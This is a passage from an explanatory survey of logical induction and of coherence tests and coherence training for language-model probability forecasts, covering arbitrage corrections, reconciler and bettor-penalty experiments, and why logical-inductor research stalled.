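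The theorems suggest more direct tests. A researcher could write slow programs whose outputs follow a hidden pattern, show a model the outputs for the first few inputs, and ask it to predict the next output before running the program. Repeating this with more examples would show how many the model needs to learn the pattern. She could also ask a model that can't run code for the probability of each possible value of a distant digit of π, after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 words of reasoning. The probabilities should stay near 10% until the model has computed something about the digit. To test introspection, she could ask the model for the probability of a statement in one session, and in another ask how likely its answer to the first question is to fall in a certain range.

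The table matches the theorems to the closest experiments described here, with a dash where there is none. It also adds a theorem on conditioning, which guarantees that a logical inductor remains one after taking on new assumptions, as long as they are consistent with its axioms and a fast program can list them.

| Theorem about a logical inductor | Nearest test of language models | Result |
|---|---|---|
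| Today's probability approaches the expected later one | Change in belief during reasoning (He and colleagues) | Positive scores in 51 of 54 step-by-step set-ups |
| | Predictions after invented data (Falck and colleagues) | Mostly passed on short runs of coin flips, failed more often on long ones |
| | Repeated answers to one question (Kim and colleagues) | Drift over about five answers, then stable averages |
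| Conditioning on new statements gives another logical inductor | Updating on experimental results (Filbry and colleagues) | Poor without reasoning, nearly exact with it on simple problems |
| | Probe readings of "Given x, P" (Dies and colleagues) | At most 0.21% of pairs exactly coherent, but typical distances small |
| It learns to trust its later probabilities | — | — |
| It learns patterns before each case is proved | — | — |
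| Once learned, a pattern stays learned | — | — |
| It learns which programs will stop, and not to wait for those that won't | — | — |
| It learns its own current probabilities | — | — |

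## Does making a model coherent make it more accurate?

Making a model's probabilities coherent can improve their total score, but usually only a little, and the one answer a user cares about may get worse. Correcting a model's answers afterwards and training the model to be coherent both remove much of the incoherence they target. Where accuracy also improved, most of the gain came from other sources, such as training on known outcomes or rereading the model's reasoning.

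### A correction that always lowers the total score

In *Probabilistic Coherence and Proper Scoring Rules* (2009), Predd and colleagues proved that for every incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set gets a better total score no matter which events occur. For the Brier score, one such set is the coherent set with the smallest sum of squared differences from the original. Dragonevskiy gives a slightly more general version with a one-line proof.

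Suppose a model answers 0.5 for a statement and 0.6 for its negation. The nearest coherent pair is 0.45 and 0.55.

| Outcome | Score | Before (0.5, 0.6) | After (0.45, 0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement true | First question | 0.2500 | 0.3025 |
| | Second question | 0.3600 | 0.3025 |
| | Total | 0.6100 | 0.6050 |
| Statement false | First question | 0.2500 | 0.2025 |
| | Second question | 0.1600 | 0.2025 |
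| | Total | 0.4100 | 0.4050 |

The total falls by 0.005 either way. If the statement is true, however, the score on the first question alone gets worse.

The proof uses the solid, dent-free shape that the coherent sets fill, which contains every possible outcome as a point. Draw one line from the nearest coherent point back to the model's answers and another from it to the actual outcome. The angle between them is at least a right angle, since otherwise some point of the shape would be nearer. By Pythagoras' theorem,

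total score after ≤ total score before − (distance moved)².

Each answer in the example moved by 0.05, and 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

Making forecasts coherent improves the score more in some outcomes than in others. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* gives the example of a forecaster who says 40% for "the candidate wins by at least 1%" and 50% for "the candidate wins by at least 5%". The nearest coherent answer is 45% for both. If she wins by 3%, this change lowers the total score (lower is better) from 0.61 to 0.505. In the other outcomes, it lowers the score by only 0.005.

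This example from the paper shows how a correction can make a forecast worse. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right, and the correction makes it wrong. The theorem still holds because the total squared error, measured against the true probabilities, falls from 0.04 to 0.025, as the second forecast improves by more than the first worsens.

The guaranteed gain is also small unless the answers are badly incoherent. For a statement and its negation, the average score improves by a quarter of the squared gap between the sum of their probabilities and 1. An improvement of 0.01 therefore requires a typical gap of 20 percentage points.

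The forecaster in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search, had gaps of about that size. Its Brier score was worse on the negations (0.1765) than on the original questions (0.1517), and the average squared gap was 0.0468. Given these numbers, correcting each question against its negation would have given both a score of about 0.152, a large improvement for the negations and almost no change for the original questions.

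### Betting a model's answers against each other

Paleka and colleagues built a program called ArbitrageForecaster that corrects answers in a similar way. Given a question, it writes related ones and asks a model all of them. It then finds the new, coherent prices that the bettor in their arbitrage metric would choose, and returns her price for the original question.

This correction has a similar guarantee. When the bettor trades with a logarithmic market maker, her profit equals the improvement in the logarithmic score, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities given to what happened. Her prices therefore score higher than the model's in every outcome. But the guarantee covers the group of questions as a whole, not the single corrected answer that ArbitrageForecaster keeps.

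The tests of the program used GPT-4o mini and covered three relations: negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. Correcting for a relation made the answers more coherent on that relation, with the largest gain for negation and the smallest for expected evidence. Correcting for negation and paraphrase together improved coherence on both. The corrections did not reliably improve forecast accuracy or coherence on other relations.

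ArbitrageForecaster's corrected answers can still be incoherent, even on the relation it targets. Suppose a model gives 50% for a question, 60% for a paraphrase, and 70% for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster compares the question with the first paraphrase and returns about 55%. When asked the first paraphrase, it compares that with the second and returns about 65%. Both answers have risen by about five points, so the gap between them is still about ten.

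Negation is easier because the negation of a negation is the original question. If the program always wrote the same negation, it would compare the same two answers whichever question came first, and its corrected answers would add up to 1. For expected evidence, the program has to choose another event to condition on, and the tester may choose a different one.

Repeating the correction increased coherence further, but each round needs corrected answers from the round before. For a relation between two questions, each round doubles the number of forecasts, so four rounds take 16 forecasts for one answer. Paleka and colleagues therefore tested only a few set-ups.

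Correcting a model's probabilities for coherence doesn't fix mistakes that are already coherent, and a correction for one relation can violate another. Suppose a model assigns 50% to rain, 60% to no rain, and 48% to rain with strong wind. Making the first two add up to 100% lowers rain to about 45%, which is less than the probability of rain with strong wind unless a separate correction lowers that too.

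### Using the reasons behind the forecasts

A forecaster's written reasons may show which of two conflicting answers to trust more. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* tested this on questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions, such as its negation, rival outcomes, and stricter or looser versions. GPT-5.1 answered every question separately and gave its reasons. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read the whole group, about seven questions on average, and produced a new probability for each.

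The researchers trained this smaller model, the reconciler, to reduce the sum of three roughly equal terms: the Brier score on questions with known outcomes, a penalty for incoherence, and a penalty for moving far from GPT-5.1's answers. They tested it on 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026. The table shows changes relative to GPT-5.1's original forecasts, and negative numbers are improvements. The third column covers probabilities that should add up to 1, and the fourth covers those that should be in a certain order, such as the probabilities of winning by 1% and by 5%.

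| Method | Brier score | Violations of sums | Violations of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| The same, trained without the incoherence penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| The same, without GPT-5.1's reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| The same, reading ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Average of ten forecasts of one question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
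| Nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the probabilities coherent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The incoherence penalty made the forecasts much more coherent without measurably changing their accuracy. The difference between 9.3% and 9.7% is well within chance. Giving the reconciler related questions did not clearly help accuracy either, since a reconciler that read ten forecasts of the same question did about as well. Removing the written reasons, however, eliminated most of the improvement. The trained reconciler was far more coherent than a plain average of ten forecasts, but not significantly more accurate.

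The paper argues that its method overcomes a trade-off between coherence and accuracy, and the results support that. But they don't show that coherence improved accuracy. The accuracy gain on the original questions came mainly from combining evidence and learning from outcomes.

GPT-5.1 satisfied every constraint when asked to, but its forecasts got worse. It was given the questions and probabilities but not its earlier reasons. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only a move to the nearest coherent set, and GPT-5.1 could choose any coherent set. For example, changing the probabilities of a statement and its negation from 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.1 would make them coherent, but much less accurate if the statement were false.

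### Why a good predictor of text contradicts itself

Dragonevskiy argues that some incoherence comes from what language models learn to do. Developers first train a model to predict the next word of existing text, and that text comes from authors who disagree with each other.

Suppose two authors write equally often about two rivers. One always says the first river is longer, and the other always denies it. The first author writes formally 80% of the time, and the second writes casually 80% of the time. The best possible prediction gives "the first river is longer" an 80% chance of coming next after a formal opening and a 20% chance after a casual one.

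If users take these predictions as probabilities about the rivers, a bettor can sell a share at 80 cents by asking formally and buy one at 20 cents by asking casually. She keeps 60 cents whichever river is longer. In general, if each author uses their preferred style with probability (1 + ρ)/2, the two prices differ by ρ. Dragonevskiy gives the profit as ρ for one share bought and one sold. With total stakes capped at one, the profit is ρ/2.

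More text or a larger model would not remove the gap, because the prediction is already perfect. Dragonevskiy accepts that a system that imitates text should give different probabilities for different styles, because style is evidence about who is writing. But when a person asks about rivers, her choice of style is not evidence about their length. He attributes the problem to using a text predictor to answer questions, and proposes adding a penalty for giving different answers to the same question.

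The argument proves that the effect can exist, but its size in practice depends on how strongly style correlates with opinion in real training text, and on later training that teaches models to answer questions. The argument doesn't explain why models fail negation checks within one style, where the perfect predictor is coherent. Dragonevskiy attributes those failures to limits of the models.

He first tested four small models: three versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and SmolLM3, with 3 billion. Before starting, he wrote down that he would abandon the project if the median profit per unit staked was below 0.05 for every model. It was at most 0.024. He accepted that result for the measure he had chosen, then analyzed the data in other ways.

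Comparing Russian yes-or-no questions with English true-or-false questions gave average profits of 0.15, 0.02 and 0.06 for the three Qwen models and 0.07 for SmolLM3. For 13% of statements, the largest Qwen model's probabilities in the two formats differed by more than 50 percentage points. That model was nearly coherent about capital cities but badly incoherent about mountain heights and river lengths. This pattern fits the theorem, but Dragonevskiy found it after the planned test had failed. He therefore wrote new success criteria before each main training experiment.

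### Training against a bettor

The first training experiment used the smallest Qwen model. Four control runs, each with a different random seed, trained it only to answer factual questions. Four other runs added a penalty equal to the profit of a bettor who looked for mismatches between a statement and its negation and between the two question formats. This bettor is at the lowest level of Dragonevskiy's ladder.

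The penalty removed nearly all the negation incoherence, but two of the four runs collapsed. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse. A model could give every statement a probability of about 50%, or it could give extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but no longer reflected whether the statements were true. On questions that required chaining comparisons, such as "A is higher than B, B is higher than C", the two collapsed runs did no better than guessing.

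He then added a calibration term, a Brier penalty on statements he knew to be true or false, and ran the main version with ten seeds. The table shows average results for the new test questions. Profits are per unit staked, and dashes mark results he did not report.

| Training | Runs | Profit on negations | Profit across formats | Facts correct | Chains correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.237 | 0.10 | 55% | 72–73% |
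| Facts, first experiment | 4 | 0.331 | 0.094 | 86% | 95% |
| Facts and bettor | 4 | 0.003 | 0.043 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts, second experiment | 10 | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% | 94% |
| Facts, bettor and calibration term | 10 | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% | 91% |
| Facts and calibration term | 10 | 0.118 | 0.137 | – | – |

With the calibration term, eight of the ten runs met Dragonevskiy's standard for stability, and one of the other two only just missed it. In these runs, he also reduced the weight of the bettor's penalty from 1 to 0.3 and kept the best version of the model from each run. Four further runs with the original weight were also accurate on average, which suggests the lower weight was not essential. Keeping the best version may still have helped.

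The bettor caused the improvement across formats, since the calibration term alone produced none. On negations, the calibration term alone produced part of the improvement, because it trains the model to answer both a statement and its negation correctly, and correct answers to the two are coherent.

Training on facts alone raised factual accuracy from 55% to 83%. Adding the bettor and the calibration term brought it to 85%, but the runs varied too much for that to count as a further gain. On Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy was 82% with both penalties and 78% without them, with six runs of each. The experiments show that a small model can become much more coherent without losing accuracy on simple facts, but they give little evidence that coherence makes it more accurate.

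The coherence spread beyond the exact statements in training. The bettor never traded on chains of three comparisons, yet profits on these fell to 0.0015, compared with 0.0036 for the untrained model and 0.020 after training on facts alone. In the first experiment, profits on "A and B" statements did not change. On Phi, a new Russian wording of "it is not the case that" gave a profit of 0.005, far below the 0.126 in the control runs but well above the profit for the wording used in training, which was almost exactly zero.

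Dragonevskiy also tried moving the untrained model's answers to the nearest coherent set. The share of correct answers rose from 53% to 61% on pairs of a statement and its negation, but fell from 50% to 47% on pairs that asked the same thing in two formats. The fall is compatible with the theorem, which concerns the Brier score and not the share of correct answers. Suppose a statement is true and a model gives it 55% in one format and 35% in the other. The correction makes both 45%. The total Brier score improves from 0.625 to 0.605, but the number of correct answers falls from one to zero because both are now below 50%.

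### Confidence that passes for coherence

The larger Qwen model was harder to train. With the smaller model's settings, one of four runs collapsed, and 51% of its factual answers were correct. Four later runs used either a weaker bettor or a stronger calibration term, and none collapsed, though there were only two runs of each.

A more serious problem concerned the 7-billion-parameter model before any of this training. Its median profit had been 0.0001, almost perfectly coherent. Dragonevskiy went back and measured how confident its answers were, using

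1 − H(*p*)/H(0.5),

where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is greatest at 50%. The result is 0 for an answer of 50% and 1 for an answer of 0% or 100%. It was close to 1 for most questions. Even the tenth percentile was between 0.70 and 0.94, depending on the type of question, and 0.70 corresponds to a probability of about 5% or 95%.

Extreme probabilities can make a model look coherent, so the apparent improvement from the small model to the larger ones may partly reflect greater confidence. The profit measure cannot distinguish greater confidence from better coherence. SmolLM3 behaved more sensibly, as it was much more confident about real places than about invented ones, so size alone may not be the cause.

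### Calibrated answers can still be incoherent

Developers could also improve calibration and hope that coherence follows. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) reported that coherence violations persisted even when calibration error fell. A simple example in Kato's *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) shows why this can happen.

Suppose an event happens half the time. A model always correctly answers 0% or 100% when asked whether it will happen, but always answers 50% when asked whether it will not happen. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, because the stated probabilities match the frequencies. Yet the two probabilities always add up to 50% or 150%, never 100%, so a bettor can make 0.25 per unit staked.

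Replacing a model's answers with the nearest coherent set is a bad choice for anyone who only needs the first question. Suppose the model gives an event a 0% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening. The nearest coherent answers are 25% and 75%. If the event doesn't happen, the change halves the total Brier score, from 0.25 to 0.125, but worsens the score on the first question from a perfect 0 to 0.0625.

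Calibration requires a model's average answers to be coherent. If a model assigns an average probability of 60% to a set of statements and 60% to their negations, at least one set of answers is miscalibrated, because the statements and their negations cannot both be true 60% of the time. By the same reasoning, the excess that Li and colleagues found in Jev's average probability for single labels shows miscalibration, even without checking any answers. Violations in opposite directions cancel out in these averages.

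Kato turns this into a method for proving a lower bound on a model's calibration error from its incoherence alone. He tested four systems on two datasets and got full results for seven of the eight combinations. The lower bound was positive in all seven, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194. The method can never show that a model is well calibrated, because a coherent model whose answers have nothing to do with the facts gets a lower bound of zero.

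### LawZero's predictor

The AI safety organization LawZero proposes making coherence part of a broader training target. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that would estimate the probability of statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities you get by starting with a broad prior over explanations of the world and conditioning on all the training data.

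The predictor can answer a question directly or use a second component, the Explainer, which proposes unobserved statements that might bear on the answer, such as a proof sketch for a conjecture. The predictor then estimates the probability of each statement, and of the answer given that statement, and averages over the statements. The training objective penalizes inconsistencies among these probabilities and is lowest only at the exact posterior, as Potash also notes, so a fully trained predictor would give the same answer either way.

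Bengio and colleagues want this penalty partly for safety. An explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support the predictor's conclusion would have to violate the relations among the stated probabilities, and training would penalize that. They acknowledge that the penalty would not catch beliefs the system can't put into words.

The design also handles disagreement between authors differently than ordinary text prediction does. The training data would record "this author wrote that the first river is longer" as a fact and leave "the first river is longer" as a separate, uncertain statement. The author's style could then be evidence about what she will write without changing the probability that the first river is longer. This would address conflicts like the one in Dragonevskiy's example, if the system learned to keep the two kinds of statement apart.

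The paper makes a theoretical argument and does not train a system. It states what converting raw text into such records must achieve but gives no program for doing it. Its accuracy claims hold in the limit of unlimited data and computation, and Bengio and colleagues expect a real predictor never to be exactly coherent. Even a perfect posterior could be wrong if the data were poor or the prior unsuitable. Accuracy would have to come from the evidence, as in the other experiments. Coherence would help the system apply what it learns about one statement to others.

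### Finding a model's beliefs without labels

Some researchers use consistency to find out what a model represents as true when they have no correct answers to train on. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues searched a model's internal activity for a signal that, like truth, takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. Wen and colleagues (2025) applied a related idea to training, using mutually consistent labels that the model itself had produced.

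Signals for properties other than truth can also pass the negation test. If a politician agrees with exactly one of each statement and its negation, a signal for her opinion passes as well as a signal for truth does. So does a signal for what most people believe, or for the exact opposite of the truth. Adding tests for relations such as "and" and "or" rules out some of these signals, but not a signal for the opinions of anyone who is consistent. Researchers need other evidence that the signal they found is the model's own belief, such as whether it is right about a few statements whose truth they know.

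### When coherence becomes the target

The reconciler experiment supports the warning of Paleka and colleagues that coherence may stop tracking accuracy once developers train for it. Versions trained with and without the incoherence penalty were equally accurate, but violations of sums were about three and a half times as large in the version without it. Using coherence to choose between them would therefore not have improved accuracy. GPT-5.1's reconciled forecasts and the nearest coherent set both had no violations, yet one was less accurate than the original forecasts and the other was more accurate.

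*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) trained models that apply several rules to a scenario. In early trials, a model trained to imitate examples of consistent reasoning did poorly on new scenarios. The researchers switched to rewarding the model when its verdict on all the rules together matched what the original model's separate verdicts implied. That reward measures agreement with the original model, so the trained model can be rewarded for repeating the original's mistakes.

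Training on correct answers may generalize better. *Revealed Rationality* cites work by Qiu and colleagues (2026), who trained models to imitate an outside model's Bayesian reasoning and found that they improved on new tasks. Andrews's own proposal is a penalty that covers every relation among a set of questions at once, which would leave fewer gaps than a list of separate checks. A forecaster that treats every basic question as a coin toss would still incur no penalty, so this method too would need to be combined with known outcomes.

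Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing relations at random during training, or having an opponent write questions it predicts the model will fail. Dragonevskiy tried a simple version of this opponent, a small network given an unlabeled mixture of genuine bets and decoys that could never guarantee a profit. The network learned to put 75% of its stakes on genuine bets, and the language model trained against it became about as coherent as before. The language model's factual accuracy stayed at 84%, but it answered only 74% of the chained comparisons correctly, compared with 91% when Dragonevskiy supplied the bets himself.

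## Why did the construct stall while coherence tests spread?

Most coherence tests come from older betting arguments, software testing and market design, not from logical induction. They spread once language models began producing probabilities that were easy to collect but hard to grade. Work on building logical inductors stalled for several reasons, although work on the theory continued. "Logical Induction" was mainly meant to prove that such a reasoner could exist, nobody had a task that called for a reasoner that slow, and the institute where it was developed took up other projects.

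### What the tests cite

Paleka and colleagues describe their work as extending the consistency checks of Fluri and colleagues. They trace the idea to metamorphic testing, a software-testing method from 1998. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 37 degrees can still check that a program gives the same value for 37 and 143 degrees. Other researchers had already applied similar checks to simple machine-learning models, image classifiers and chatbots.

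The arbitrage metric uses a market maker that the economist Robin Hanson described in 2002. Paleka and colleagues cite the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy for the Dutch book argument. They do not cite *Logical Induction*.

However, one of the paper's two lead authors, Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, knew the construction well. In February 2024, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh called it the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty and restated its algorithm in detail. Later that year, Paleka and colleagues presented an early version of their paper, with Pallavi Sudhir as first author, at the Agentic Markets workshop. The final paper credits Paleka and Pallavi Sudhir with the checks and the metrics, and Pallavi Sudhir with the idea for ArbitrageForecaster, the program that corrects a model's answers by betting them against each other.

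ArbitrageForecaster mathematically resembles a logical inductor. Paleka and colleagues prove that if the correction is applied repeatedly and the answers settle at values strictly between 0 and 1, the bettor's guaranteed profit shrinks to zero. A logical inductor's market maker also searches for prices at which its traders have almost nothing to gain. But a logical inductor gets its probabilities from traders, whereas ArbitrageForecaster adjusts answers a model has already given.

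The resemblance may come from Pallavi Sudhir's knowledge of logical induction, or only from the idea of a market, which predates both pieces of work. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock that also treats probabilities as prices. Statisticians had also developed defensive forecasting, a way to choose probabilities that leave a betting opponent nothing to gain.

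Andrews and Sarkar start from de Finetti's theorem and describe the work of Paleka and colleagues as the closest to their own. Dragonevskiy is the one who openly credits logical induction. He borrows its idea of judging a reasoner by whether bettors with limited computing power can exploit it, and pairs this with a 2014 proposal by Barak and Steurer about the beliefs of limited reasoners. "We borrow both intuitions," he writes. For the profit measure, he cites Schervish and co-authors, who in 2002 measured incoherence by guaranteed betting losses.

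Apart from Dragonevskiy's limited bettors, nothing in these tests depends on logical induction. If nobody had published it, researchers in 2023 would still have had de Finetti's theorem, a way to compute a guaranteed profit, Hanson's market maker and language models to test. Logical induction also draws on de Finetti, since Garrabrant and colleagues present their criterion as a weaker form of his ban on Dutch books.

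### A proof, not a program

Perhaps nobody built a useful inductor because building one was never the goal. *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, a page by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about its research, says that for safety purposes the institute prefers a mathematical equation for general intelligence to "an impressive but poorly-understood code kludge". Andrew Critch, a co-author of *Logical Induction*, gave a conference talk on it in 2016. The talk's description, *Andrew Critch logical induction progress in AI alignment* (2016), says that MIRI wanted to reason about highly advanced AI systems before they existed.

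Researchers also had a mathematical question to answer. Garrabrant and colleagues write that it was unclear what would count as a solution to logical uncertainty, so researchers listed properties that a good reasoner should have and looked for conflicts among them. One such property was computability, which was not easy to satisfy. For example, a 2013 proposal by Hutter and co-authors for assigning probabilities to logical statements has no computable approximation. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that a single computable program could have a dozen of the listed properties, and the program's speed didn't matter for that purpose.

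This explains the priorities of Garrabrant and colleagues but not why others left the construction alone. They published it in full and suggested how to make a practical version. Slow algorithms sometimes lead to fast ones, as happened in linear programming. In 1979, Leonid Khachiyan proved that a computer can solve any linear program in polynomial time, but his method was too slow to be useful. Five years later, Narendra Karmarkar published a method that worked well in practice. People had a strong reason to want a faster method because businesses were already solving linear programs every day, whereas logical induction had no such users.

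### Guarantees that no experiment can refute

A logical inductor's guarantees are asymptotic, so a thousand days of poor probabilities would not refute them. A researcher might reasonably choose a project more likely to produce a clear result.

Coherence tests give clear results quickly. Paleka and colleagues found that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, failed between 24% and 65% of the checks built from forecasting-site questions, depending on the relation. Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers. Dragonevskiy could decide before measuring anything that he would abandon his project if incoherence fell below a specific level.

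But many useful methods have only asymptotic guarantees. Statisticians rely on Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that estimate probabilities by taking many random steps. The basic theorem guarantees the right answer only in the limit, and users often can't calculate how many steps they need. They use these methods anyway because each step takes little compute and the estimates work well on problems they care about.

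A researcher could judge a small inductor the same way, by testing whether it predicts the outputs of slow programs better than another method does. The form of the guarantees therefore made experiments less attractive but didn't rule them out. The full algorithm also needs an enormous amount of computation, which probably discouraged people more.

### No task for a slow inductor

A logical inductor needs statements in a formal language and a steady supply of proofs. Many people who work with such statements want a proof and have little use for a probability. For example, an engineer checking a chip design wants to know that the chip will never give a wrong sum, so a 97% probability that it won't is not enough.

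Forecasters want probabilities for questions that nobody can settle by proof from axioms, such as whether Canada will adopt an AI policy by 2028. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh argue that logical induction "cannot be readily extended beyond the realm of formal logic". They acknowledge that it does something like learning from observation when the axioms neither prove nor disprove a statement, though without using the statement's logical structure.

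They also object that the user has to choose the axioms. An inductor that receives its proofs from Peano arithmetic learns to predict what Peano arithmetic proves, but this does not explain why anyone should trust Peano arithmetic. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh would like the market to settle that question too, so that ideally people would believe in a formal theory because traders who used it made a lot of money. They think this would matter for designing an agent that forms its own beliefs about mathematics, because the agent could then look beyond the limits of any one theory.

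Probabilities of unproved statements have at least one plausible use. A mathematician with twenty conjectures and a free month could use them to decide which conjecture to work on. But the known algorithm for logical induction is too slow and unfocused for this.

### Language models supply the probabilities

The traders in a logical inductor both supply opinions about statements and correct inconsistencies among the prices. A language model can now give an opinion on almost any question within seconds, so a researcher interested in coherence can start from those opinions and look only for inconsistencies.

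Looking for them is cheap, since each check takes only a few questions. Using a market to produce better probabilities is still expensive, even with a language model. If ArbitrageForecaster corrected for all ten relations, it would call the model 49 times for each question. Every further round would multiply this by 49, so four rounds would take

49⁴ ≈ 5.8 million calls.

Paleka and colleagues estimated the cost per question with GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, at about two cents for one round and $2,500 for four rounds.

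They did run versions that needed less compute, with mixed results. The table shows average violations on the arbitrage metric (lower is better) for questions from news articles.

| Correction | Negation | Chained conditional | All ten relations | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.084 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation, four rounds | 0.004 | 0.136 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase, four rounds | 0.024 | 0.079 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
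| Expected evidence, four times | 0.025 | 0.044 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Correcting for negation almost eliminated negation violations but made the forecasts less coherent overall and less accurate. Correcting for expected evidence, which uses other events that might bear on the question, improved every reported measure. These runs were preliminary, and Paleka and colleagues did not consider the gains in accuracy reliable. Still, the results show that correcting incoherent probabilities is harder than testing for incoherence, which helps explain why most researchers have only run tests.

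The arrival of language models explains the spread of coherence tests better than it explains the stall. *Logical Induction* came out in 2016, and language models did not offer usable forecasts until years later, so something else must have kept people from building inductors in the meantime. The tests also do only part of an inductor's job, because they find conflicts between answers but don't repair them.

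### Forecasts that nobody can grade yet

According to Paleka and colleagues, language models generally forecast worse than humans until 2024, when several research groups reported that their systems could rival the forecasts on sites such as Metaculus. This created a practical problem, because the forecasts that matter most for decisions are often about events many years away, which nobody can score until they happen.

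The usual alternative is to ask a model about past events. That works only if the model didn't learn the outcomes in training, and developers often don't reveal enough about their training data for an outsider to tell. Some subjects also have few suitable past events. A researcher in 2019, for example, had little on which to test a system's ability to forecast a pandemic. Coherence tests avoid both problems because they don't use outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar give this as a main advantage of their method, and Fluri and colleagues had a similar motive for testing a chess engine.

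Language models are also much easier to test this way than people, because a model can answer each question in a new session with no memory of the others. A human forecaster who is asked two questions about the same stock will remember her first answer and may adjust the second to be consistent with it. Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 separate answers, more than any human panel could realistically have given.

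Coherence tests may have spread partly because researchers had no better way to grade forecasts about 2028 before the outcomes were known. That does not make coherence a good grade, since a forecaster can be coherent and useless. But the need for early grades fits the timing well, and the researchers themselves gave it as a reason. It also explains why logical induction was of little help to them, since its criterion cannot grade a finite list of forecasts.

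### The institute's change of direction

*Logical Induction* had five authors, and four of them could have moved on with little effect if another group had been ready to continue the work. But the subject was closely tied to one small institute. Soares and Fallenstein set out the institute's technical agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, which gave logical uncertainty its own section next to decision theory.

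MIRI's priorities began to shift within about a year of the 2016 paper. It called 2017 "a big transitional year" because it took on new projects that relied much more on hands-on programming. It later hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer.

By March 2018, logical uncertainty had a smaller place in MIRI's plans. *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) divides the institute's alignment research into five categories. It lists logical uncertainty as one of several examples under embedded world-models, which covers how a reasoner can model a large world that includes the reasoner. Garrabrant, first author of *Logical Induction*, was then leading MIRI's agent foundations program. He had not abandoned logical induction, since MIRI's *April 2018 Newsletter* (2018) reports that he had presented it at a workshop on economic theory.

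That November, Nate Soares, the institute's executive director and another co-author, announced its new research directions. Bensinger (2018) shared the announcement on LessWrong on November 22 in *On MIRI's new research directions*. According to MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018), the new work focused on "deconfusion", meaning research to clear up basic conceptual confusions, and the institute would keep new results private by default.

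Because of this policy, researchers at the institute might not have published any progress they made on faster inductors after 2018. A search of public papers and code could therefore make the work look more neglected than it was.

The change of direction also explains less than it first appears to. The institute kept working on theory. In 2018, Garrabrant and Abram Demski wrote *Embedded Agency*, an introduction to problems that include logical uncertainty. The logical induction paper was also public, so university groups could have built on it whatever the institute did. And the stall may have caused the change of direction, if the institute left logical induction behind because the next steps looked unpromising.

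### Did the theory stall?

Someone who works on the theory could object that logical induction did not stall. Researchers have continued to publish results on it and related ideas, and mathematicians don't usually measure a theorem's success by how many people have turned it into software.

Two examples appeared in the summer of 2018, and Bensinger listed both in the institute's newsletters. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria* connected the construction to game theory. In a correlated equilibrium, each player receives a private recommendation from a common source and has no reason to depart from it. For example, a driver who sees a green light expects the cross traffic to have red, so the driver does best to go. In *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models*, Vanessa Kosoy studied how to predict an endless sequence of observations from the ones made so far.

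The theory of bounded inductive rationality followed in 2023, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh published their market for unverifiable statements in 2024. Theoretical work therefore continued, but the experimental program never started. Theorists have mostly extended the framework or proposed alternatives, without estimating how much computation a useful inductor would need.

### Could machine-learning researchers use it?

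Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm impractical, but they believed the criterion captured part of what it means to reason well with limited computing power. This belief doesn't depend on anyone running the algorithm.

Dragonevskiy's results suggest that machine-learning researchers can make some use of such work. He kept the limited bettors and dropped the rest of the construction, which he describes as using the idea "at finite, learnable scale". His small models became much more coherent, which suggests that the idea is useful in training. However, his penalty works on statements whose logical relations he already knows. It doesn't test whether a program can discover such relations before anyone proves them, which is the more distinctive achievement of a logical inductor.

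Paleka and colleagues suggest a way to use a market in training, which they compare to AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero searched ahead to find better moves than its neural network first suggested, then trained the network to match the results of the search. A forecaster could similarly answer a question, let ArbitrageForecaster use bets to correct the answer over several rounds, and train on the corrected answer so that it needed less correction next time. The market, which takes a lot of compute, would then run only during training.

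The results for negation show how this could go wrong. If the market corrected only a few relations, the model might learn to satisfy those but become less accurate and less consistent with the other relations. Paleka and colleagues say that developers should weigh the safety risks and benefits before training models to be more coherent.
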